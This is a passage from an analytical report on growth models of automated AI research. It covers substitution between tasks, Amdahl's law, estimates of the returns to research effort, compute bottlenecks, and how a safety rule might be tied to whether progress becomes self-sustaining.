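The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If σ is zero, it can't make up for any of it, and the task with the least work limits the whole project. Tadepalli considers values between zero and one. As long as AI labour is plentiful enough for people to spend all their time on the tasks that AI cannot do:

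capacity = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 the formula reduces to the smaller of X/α, the AI labour per automated task, and L/(1−α), the human labour per remaining task.

Unlimited AI labour would raise capacity to a ceiling of L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). When σ is zero, the ceiling is L/(1−α), which is again Amdahl's limit. The ceiling is then ten times the human workforce at 90% automation and a hundred times at 99%.

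Finite AI labour sets a second limit. A company can never get more research than its total labour, L + X, and it gets that much only if every task receives an equal amount of work. AI supplies a fraction X/(L + X) of the labour, so to reach that maximum it must be able to do at least that fraction of the tasks. Tadepalli calls this fraction α*. Automation beyond α* adds nothing, because spreading the same AI labour over more tasks would leave too little for each, so people go back to helping with tasks that AI can do.

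Suppose that a company's chips supply 30 times as much labour as its researchers. Then α* is 30/31, or about 97%.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Capacity if tasks cannot substitute for one another (σ = 0) | Capacity with some substitution (σ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2L | 5L |
| 80% | 5L | 19L |
| 90% | 10L | 28L |
| 95% | 20L | 30.8L |
| 97% and above | 31L | 31L |

With no substitution, there is a definite kink. Capacity rises more and more steeply until about 97% of tasks are automated, then stays at its maximum. Automating the last 3% makes no difference to how much research the company can do.

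If σ is 0.61, a value Tadepalli takes from Epoch AI's model of automation, capacity has already reached about 90% of its maximum when AI can do 90% of the tasks. The curve flattens gradually, so a company automating more and more tasks would have trouble identifying when the change happened.

The kink moves closer to the last task as AI labour becomes more plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. With a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour, α* is 99.9%. With no substitution, automating 90% of the tasks would then give a capacity of 10L out of a possible 1,001L, and automating 99% would give 100L. Most of the gain would come from automating the last 1%, almost as Amdahl's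 law implies. At σ = 0.61, automating 90% would give about 207L and automating 99% about 959L.

Whether full automation is a sharp break depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured well for AI research. If a company can make up for a slow task by doing more of another, such as running extra simulations when it lacks good judgement about which experiment to try, the approach to full automation is smooth. If it can't, automating the last few tasks makes a large difference.

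### Two conditions for an explosion

Capacity at a given moment doesn't settle whether progress feeds on itself. For that, Tadepalli puts research capacity into the growth equation, where λ allows for duplicated work and β for the growing difficulty of finding improvements:

growth rate = capacity^λ ÷ technology^β

He assumes that each 1% rise in the level of AI technology makes AI labour η% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. He also holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

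Capacity cannot exceed L + X, so in the long run it cannot grow faster than AI labour, which rises by η% for each 1% of technology. It cannot exceed the ceiling set by human-only tasks either, and that ceiling rises by μ/(1−σ)%. Over time, capacity therefore grows at the slower of these two rates. For the growth rate to keep rising, capacity raised to the power λ has to outpace the growing difficulty on both counts:

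- efficiency condition: λη > β
- capability condition: λμ/(1−σ) > β

In an invented example, λ is 1, β and σ are both 0.5, η is 0.6 and μ is 0.35. Capacity can then grow by 0.6% on the first count and 0.7% on the second. Both exceed 0.5%, so progress eventually accelerates, by about 26% for each tenfold rise in technology. People do all the tasks at the start. After a thousandfold improvement in technology, about 9% of the tasks still need people, and after a millionfold improvement about 0.8% do. The share never reaches zero. In the equations, technology becomes infinite on a particular date while people are still doing some of the tasks, although the objections to real singularities apply here too.

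With μ lowered to 0.2, the ceiling rises by only 0.4%, so human-only tasks hold research back more and more, however cheap AI labour becomes. This is the weak-links case, in which rapid automation of the easy tasks ends in a slowdown.

A different failure occurs if μ goes back to 0.35 and η falls to 0.4. AI takes over tasks quickly, but the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements. The pace of progress eventually falls by about a fifth for each tenfold rise in technology. Automating more tasks can't prevent this, because L + X limits capacity even when AI can do every task. The efficiency condition is equivalent to requiring that the returns to research, r, exceed one when the gains come from running AI models more efficiently.

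In this model, automating the last human task is neither necessary for an explosion nor enough to cause one. When Tadepalli applied the model to recent data, the efficiency condition failed more often, which would make the supply of AI labour a more likely obstacle than the remaining human tasks.

The result assumes that μ is constant, so each improvement in technology has to remove the same fraction of the remaining human work, including the last and presumably hardest parts. If 1% of tasks stayed with people permanently, the ceiling would stop rising and growth would eventually slow. How soon it slowed would again depend on substitution, because the ceiling would be 100L at σ = 0 but about 134,000L at σ = 0.61. Research might reach some other limit long before the higher ceiling.

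Tadepalli also models an AI system that becomes better than any person at a task as more efficient at it, so enough lower-quality work could replace that system's work. This may be reasonable for writing code, but it is much less plausible for choosing research directions, where one excellent choice can be worth more than a thousand ordinary ones. He says the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement and is not suited to the period after full automation.

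### Fast automation

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about bottlenecks using a broader growth model. In this model, several research sectors depend on one another, so better software can help with chip design and better chips can help with software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

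Amdahl's law shows why rapid automation can take the place of complete automation. Suppose that people still do 10% of the work and that this share halves every year. With no substitution between tasks, research output is limited to 10 times what the human workforce could produce alone now, 20 times after a year, 40 times after two and 80 times after three. The limit keeps doubling every year for as long as the human share keeps halving, even though that share never reaches zero.

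A chart of the automated share would seem to level off, rising from 90% to 95%, then to 97.5% and 98.75%, even as the limit on research doubled every year. Plotting the remaining human share on a logarithmic scale would be much more informative.

A simulation in the same paper, based on recent trends in AI progress, produces a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other sectors. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, so it doesn't test whether the last software task matters. It does suggest that a singularity could occur while the rest of the economy is far from fully automated. A company might meet the conditions for explosive growth at different times depending on how much outside research one counts.

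Chan and colleagues take the work of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion. They add that there are no data on which AI research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest. If the last tasks remain unautomated for a decade, an argument that depends on speed will fail.

### What limits research once people do not

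Full automation removes the last human task, but not all of a research project's time is spent on human work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on thinking and programming and 40 on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does all the thinking and programming instantly, the project still takes 40 days, so the speed-up is only 2.5-fold. By Amdahl's law, the waiting limits the speed-up just as the last human task did.

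How much a chip shortage would slow these experiments depends on their size. If small tests can show what will work in the largest models, better algorithms let the same chips run more tests. If useful tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence that Chan and colleagues review suggests software alone could not produce an explosion. They consider this unsettled, because researchers can already extrapolate from some very small tests and might learn to do so more reliably.

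A common argument is that labour must matter a great deal even if chips are scarce. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company called SlowCorp with a fiftieth of the usual working time, a fifth of the usual staff, and no researchers or engineers of above-average ability. It guesses that an ordinary AI company would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of their speed.

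The argument is convincing about the effect of removing researchers, but less convincing about the effect of adding them. A restaurant that lost nine tenths of its cooks would serve far fewer meals, but one with ten times as many cooks would not serve ten times as many meals, because it would run out of stoves. The thought experiment suggests that labour is scarce in AI research now, but the first effect of automation is to reduce that scarcity.

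Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. Training on problems with checkable answers eases the shortage. AI research suits this approach fairly well because an AI agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result.

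A large training run can take three months or more, and this time helps set the minimum generation time in Ord's argument. A company could partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model with further training, or by finding methods that reach the same level of ability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues do not know how far either approach can go.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit that earlier growth models left out. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that two factories making the same robot can produce twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do those parts at the same time and combine the results.

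The usual growth equation allows for some duplication of work but sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about eight times as fast, and another thousandfold increase multiplies the speed by eight again. Trammell thinks this cannot hold indefinitely, because a field can use only so many researchers at any given moment. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times in a row.

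He gives two reasons why this applies to AI research. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips can run more experiments side by side but can't make each one faster. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. They can't try everything at once, because even storing every possible version of a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in many times the age of the universe.

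Better tools can raise the limit. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power at once. What follows full automation depends on how fast such tools improve:

- If the limit on parallel work rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result about r still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the level of technology, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
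- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, full automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

An r below one would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above one would no longer be enough to predict one.

Trammell nonetheless thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and don't need years of training. He suggests that switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time jump in how much work can be done in parallel. This jump would come when AI replaces people, so full automation would have its own effect even if no acceleration followed.

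AI systems also have a disadvantage here, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to be able to make AI teams more varied over time. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and recording the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. Researchers have barely studied this question.

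### Temporary spurts and repeated crossings

A growth spurt stalls when AI can improve only one of two processes that training needs. Cunningham and colleagues give the rule for overall efficiency A, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI improves only the second process, each further improvement raises overall efficiency by less. When that process uses nearly all of the computing power, making it 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by nearly 1%. When the two processes use equal amounts, the gain is 0.5%. When the second has become ten times as efficient as the first, it uses only an eleventh of the total, and the gain is 0.09%.

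The effect on acceleration is large. If s is the share of computing power that the improvable process uses, the condition for overall efficiency to accelerate becomes:

direct feedback + (strength of the path through AI × s) − (1 − s) > 1

The last term on the left accounts for each improvement having a smaller effect than the last. Suppose direct feedback is 0.7 and the path through AI has a strength of 2. When s is ten elevenths, the total is about 2.4, and progress accelerates strongly. The total falls to 1.2 when the two processes use equal amounts of computing power, and to roughly zero when s is one eleventh. Progress therefore speeds up at first, then stalls after s falls to about 43% and the total drops below the threshold.

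Now suppose a later model learns to improve the first process, which by then uses ten elevenths of the computing power. If the other values are the same, the total jumps back to about 2.4 and a new spurt begins. Self-sustaining acceleration would have started, stopped and started again without AI ever having automated all research.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, reach a similar pattern by a different route. They compare improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. A person can reach any apple, given time. An AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only up to a certain height. The apples that remain after both have worked are:

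apples remaining = h × e^(−(human picking + agent picking)) + (1 − h) × e^(−human picking)

Here h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and each amount of picking is the money spent multiplied by the picker's speed. If h is 0.6, agents working alone will always leave at least 40% of the apples, no matter how much a company spends on them. If people have already picked half of the apples at every height, agents can reduce the share left to 20%. Agents can therefore improve on the best that people have achieved and still be unable to replace them.

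Most growth models treat AI as either a tool that multiplies what people do or a substitute for them, and both imply a lasting acceleration when AI improves. In the apple-picking model, a new generation of agents produces a one-time jump. A company spends on agents until the low apples become scarce, then relies on people again, whose percentage rate of progress is the same as before. Running the agent a second time adds little, so although one agent may do as much as a human researcher does in a week, two agents won't do as much as two researchers.

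In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, for example, a new training method called Muon, developed by human researchers, cut the time by 21%. By early 2026, AI systems had contributed changes such as replacing slow loops with faster library functions, which saved about 1.2%, and merging two operations on the chip, which saved about 0.9%. More capable models have appeared since, so these figures are weak evidence of what AI systems can do now.

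To turn this into a model of self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let each apple make the next generation of agents a little taller. Progress without further human work is self-sustaining if:

density of apples at the edge of reach × height gained per apple > 1

If the product is 1.25, each generation's gain in height is 25% larger than the last. If the apples thin out and the product falls to 0.75, each gain is 25% smaller. A tree with many low apples, a sparse middle and a dense top would produce an acceleration, a slowdown and another acceleration, provided the agents or their human colleagues got through the middle. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that most of the apples in training a model from scratch are high up, because tests are slow and expensive. Ways of getting better results out of a finished model are cheaper to test, so more of them should be within reach.

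The equations also imply a change at the limit of human reach, because people have already picked some of the apples below that limit but none above it. If people have picked 80% of the apples just below the limit, an agent that grows past it finds five times as many new apples for the same gain in height, assuming the tree is equally dense on both sides. This is a reason, independent of Amdahl's law, to expect a change when AI surpasses people at every part of research. But it assumes a hard limit to what people can discover, which is a simplification, and Cunningham and Shetty present their model of self-improvement only as a proof of concept.

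They do not expect the jumps to be easy to see. Companies release models and improve the software around them so often that successive jumps would merge. Human discoveries open up new improvements for agents to find, and agents also help people with their work. Total progress could look smooth even if each part came in bursts.

If loop strength can cross 1 several times, a safety rule based on this crossing needs to specify more than the date it first happens. If the rule lapses whenever acceleration stops, a company might be free of it just before the next spurt. But if it stays in force permanently, a brief acceleration in one narrow part of model training would be enough to trigger it.

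## Estimates from past data: how close the returns are to one

A safety rule tied to loop strength requires measuring that strength. Most attempts start with the returns to research, r, because researchers can estimate r from past data before AI takes over their work. The central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of the ranges around them include one.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

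The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. The definition of r uses cumulative effort, but yearly staff numbers are enough when effort grows at a steady rate, because cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate.

The division gives the right answer only if efficiency grows at a steady rate, which means that each year's extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The true r is higher than the division suggests if progress is speeding up, because effort is then more than offsetting the difficulty, and lower if progress is slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for the past, when algorithmic progress was fairly smooth, but do not expect it to hold once AI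 begins to accelerate research, so the method would become unreliable at about the time it was needed for a safety rule.

Both growth rates are also uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that efficiency in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, rose about threefold a year. For the whole development process, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5-fold and Ho (2026) tenfold. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Combining these figures gives very different values of r:

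| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | r if research inputs double each year | r if research inputs triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, all sizes together) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process, lower estimate) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (whole process, higher estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

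The estimate of r also depends on whose work is counted. Tadepalli reports that staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, but that research and engineering staff across the whole sector has grown by only about 23% a year. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, his central figure, r is 1.07 with the first growth rate and 4.4 with the second. Leading companies use ideas from outside, so counting only their own staff omits some of the work that contributes to their progress. But most people in the wider sector do not work on the most advanced models, so counting all of them understates the growth in research effort.

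Chips for experiments are also a research input. If they account for two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, total inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year and the same calculation gives an r of 0.8.

Even a perfect estimate for human researchers would apply to AI researchers only if returns diminish in the same way for both. Cunningham and colleagues assume they do, by combining people, AI systems and experiments into a single measure of effort. Nobody has yet tested this assumption, because AI supplied very little of the research effort in the years the data cover.

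### What the estimates have found

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied five areas of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a chess program, and gave an r of 0.83. They found statistically significant evidence that more work on the program led to faster progress, but they call this evidence weak. Programmers may do more work when improvements are easy to find, and the researchers could not correct for that with the data they had. They also warn that dividing the two growth rates would probably give a substantially higher figure for chess than their own.

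In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models and for computer vision, such as recognising objects in images. They warn in the subtitle that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
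| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
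| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, with chips still growing | none given | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, on fixed chips | none given | 0.5–2 |
| Forethought | AI software, on fixed chips | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges are of different kinds. Erdil and colleagues calculated 90% intervals for four of their five areas, and Tadepalli calculated a 95% interval for chess from Erdil and colleagues' standard error. The ranges from Eth and Davidson and from Forethought are judgements.

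Only two of the ranges, those for logic solvers and language models, lie entirely above one. Logic solvers have little to do with training an AI model. Language models are the most relevant subject in the table, but the lower end of their range is only 1.07.

Eth and Davidson also made a much broader comparison. Across many kinds of algorithm, the median rate of improvement on large problems was 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution. Nearly half of the kinds of algorithm in the data had barely improved, so using a kind slightly below the median would have given an r close to zero.

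Their range of 1 to 4 for AI software starts from the computer vision figure. They think it could be up to twice as high after counting improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new abilities. That range applies if companies keep buying chips. For a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2. The figure depends on whether progress needs large experiments.

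### How the adjustments change the answer

Forethought shows every step from the data to its estimate of 1.2.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the new abilities that more efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Stop the growth in chips for experiments | 3 |
| Stop researchers from moving on to ever larger training runs | 1.7 |
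| Allow for returns that worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final estimate is close to the starting point because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Leaving out only the doubling for new abilities gives about 0.6, while leaving out only the correction for larger training runs gives about 2.1.

Both adjustments have limited evidence behind them. For the first, small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so Forethought uses 2. The second comes from comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which kept the level of performance fixed, found a doubling every 16 months. Forethought multiplies r by 9/16 to correct for the difference.

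The final range runs from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2, or 0.4 to 3.6. If r is spread evenly over that range on a log scale, it has about a 58% chance of being above one. This percentage is Forethought's judgement of the evidence, not an observed frequency.

### A calibration of the whole loop

An estimate of r shows how research responds to effort, but not how much effort AI is adding today. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate both. They rearrange their condition for self-sustaining acceleration so that it becomes a product of three numbers:

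r × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

This product exceeds one exactly when loop strength does, provided that algorithms do not already sustain their own acceleration without help from AI.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to one because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips for experiments have all grown roughly threefold a year. The last number comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among past models, a tenfold increase in training compute has gone with a score about 15 points higher, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add just as much, which is a response of 6.5 in the units of their equation.

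They have almost no evidence for the middle number, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the product to exceed one. It must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. This is the threshold because a doubling of efficiency raises the score by 4.5 points, and 4.5 gains of about 15% roughly double the research effort. If r is one, that is just enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency in the same time.

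Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. Averaging 15% a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

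The calculation suggests that progress was not self-sustaining over this period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also measures the gain only on tasks that people do, which are just part of research, so research as a whole should have sped up by less. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model whose score marks the end of the 16 points.

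Other errors could push the result the other way. At 9% a point and an r of one, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the product would rise to about 1.06 and the same fourfold gain would be just enough, so the conclusion depends on which value of r is right.

An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. The same fourfold gain would result if each of the first eight points added 4% and each of the last eight added about 14%, which would put the latest models close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each point is growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

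However, r may have fallen at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this as a research input would lower r unless algorithmic efficiency also grew much faster. Cunningham and colleagues leave this input out because they do not know how much of the research budget it represents.

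They also suggest a way to estimate the middle number without relying on what staff say. If a company spends its research budget well, 1% more of any input should raise research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. Older data on the trade-off between training a model and running it suggest that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the model. Even at 30%, a company would need to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, and at the lower figure no share would be large enough. This is only a rough check, because companies have not published these shares and the trade-off comes from two separate studies of older models, but it points in the same direction as the survey.

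### Separate estimates for efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion are that returns exceed one for both efficiency and capability. He estimates each returns figure by dividing growth rates.

For efficiency, he wants to know how much cheaper it becomes to run an AI system at a fixed performance level, because this determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. Only one of his sources, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), measures this directly. It infers the change from what providers charge to run open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files. Because this evidence covers few models and a short period, he combines it with three estimates of training efficiency.

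| Evidence | Yearly rise in efficiency | Weight | Returns from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling price of a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power for pretraining language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power for training image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in language-model training that are the same at every scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

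The weighted result is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The weights are a judgement, and the same method would give about 1.26 without the last row. The periods also differ, since the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and the staff data begin in late 2022.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, assuming that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He then uses 96 tasks that METR's human testers completed to estimate how research work is spread across short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work.

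Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. After allowing for some substitution between tasks, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. An estimate of 3.45 means that each doubling of cumulative research would multiply the limit that human-only tasks place on research by about eleven.

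This figure is well above one, but it is uncertain because the data include few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can last for months. If he includes tasks of one to four hours when fitting the spread of long tasks, each doubling of the horizon takes over only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Removing all substitution between tasks has a similar effect. Making both changes reduces the returns to about 0.5.

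Task length also doesn't fully measure difficulty. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and they require little context. AI could therefore master eight-hour tasks like these and still fail at an eight-hour task in a real laboratory. If laboratory tasks stay difficult for much longer, 3.45 is too high.

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli runs a simulation with 200,000 random draws from plausible ranges for each input. Both returns exceed one in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency return falls short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

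He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and a different choice would give a different percentage. The data come from past AI development and may not reflect the present. The model also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential obstacles.

He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress is also the main source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulation. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, whereas knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth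 with the fastest.

By contrast, measuring the growth rate of METR's time horizon more precisely would remove almost none of the uncertainty in this model about whether progress will sustain itself, even though the horizon is among the best-known measures of AI progress.

### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these calculations assume that an improvement in algorithms reduces the computing power needed by the same proportion at every scale, so that a method that halves what a small model needs also halves what the largest model needs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by retraining old designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolating the results to the largest models.

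They accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models grow contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. One of the scale-dependent changes was replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another was a new rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from.

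Companies that kept increasing the size of their training runs therefore saw very large gains, while developers of small models progressed much more slowly. Growth in the number of chips may have produced part of the apparent return to research effort. That part would shrink or disappear in a software intelligence explosion, because the number of chips would stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow algorithmic progress by making large-scale improvements harder to discover and use.

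Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. Their analysis of language models allowed for improvements that grow with scale, but they called the effect negligible. However, they fitted equations to models that other people had already trained, and newer models tend to be larger, so it is difficult to separate the effect of better methods from that of size. Retraining models lets researchers change one thing at a time. Cunningham and colleagues regard the newer result as conclusive about the past, although it still relies on extrapolation for the largest models.

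The result's implications for the future are less clear. Tadepalli combines evidence that gives returns of 0.10 when counting only gains that are the same at every scale, and 1.15 when counting all gains in pretraining. A company with a large, fixed stock of chips would probably have returns somewhere between the two. It could still discover and use methods that work only at its own scale, which the lower figure ignores. But it could not keep moving to larger scales where nobody has yet found the easy improvements, and the higher figure includes gains from doing so.

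Scale can even make an explosion more likely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, points out that if progress depends on scale, capabilities may improve much more on a fixed stock of chips when that stock is large. Companies will reach full automation with far more chips than they have had for most of the period in the data. And if researchers favoured large-scale methods only because their stock kept growing, the record is weak evidence of what they could have found on a fixed one.

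The dependence on scale also affects the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that better algorithms raise the ECI as much as more chips do. If better algorithms raised it only half as much on a fixed set of chips, each point would have to increase research productivity by about 31%, and the reported 9% would fall much further short.

### Whether labour can replace chips

An r above one leads to an explosion only if more AI researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to test whether they can by looking at how AI companies had responded to changes in the relative price of labour and computing power. The two are good substitutes if a company readily replaces one with the other when prices change, but a company that keeps them in fixed proportions regardless of price probably needs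 both.

They got opposite answers from two ways of counting computing power. When they counted all the computing power used for research, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means labour can replace chips fairly easily. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour cannot replace missing experiments at all.

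The size of experiments explains how this can happen. A company might have 100 times as many chips as it had some years ago, while its largest models also need 100 times as much computing power. Each researcher then has far more total computing power than before, but the company can run no more full-scale experiments than it could at the start, even though chips have become much cheaper. Counting total computing power makes it look as if the company is replacing labour with cheap chips, while counting full-scale experiments makes it look as if the company needs a fixed number of experiments for each researcher.

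Which count is more accurate depends on how well small experiments can stand in for large ones. If they can't, extra AI researchers would achieve little with a fixed stock of chips, even if r, measured from staff numbers, were 2 or 3. Forethought's simulation uses an elasticity of one, a value that lies between the two results but was not estimated from either.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. For a company with fixed chips, this uncertainty may matter more than whether r is 0.9 or 1.2, and most of the ranges for r do not include it.

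### A threshold inside the margin of error

At Tadepalli's central values, efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year and the returns to efficiency are 1.07. If efficiency rose 2.4-fold a year, the returns would be almost exactly one. A company would therefore have to measure its yearly progress to within a few per cent to know which side of the threshold it was on, but the evidence in Tadepalli's table ranges from 1.09-fold to 3.2-fold.

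A small error in the estimate of r would matter little, since the pace of progress is nearly the same just above and just below one. But the interval includes values as far apart as 0.45 and 2.52, and the data do not yet rule out either. Forethought's median assumption is that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel raises the pace of progress by only about 23%. Under that assumption, ten doublings of efficiency would slow progress to about 8% of its starting pace if r is 0.45, or speed it up to about 3.5 times its starting pace if r is 2.52.

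A rule could deal with this by assigning the burden of proof. If developers had to show that r was below one before automating further, all of them would fail, because none of the published ranges lies entirely below one. If a regulator had to show that r was above one, developers could reply that most of those ranges include values below one. Even proof that r was above one would not settle the matter, since loop strength also depends on how much AI adds to research. While the uncertainty is this large, the burden of proof would decide when the rule applied, and choosing who bears it is as much a matter of convention as choosing a percentage.

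## Tests of AI systems: superhuman coding as a milestone

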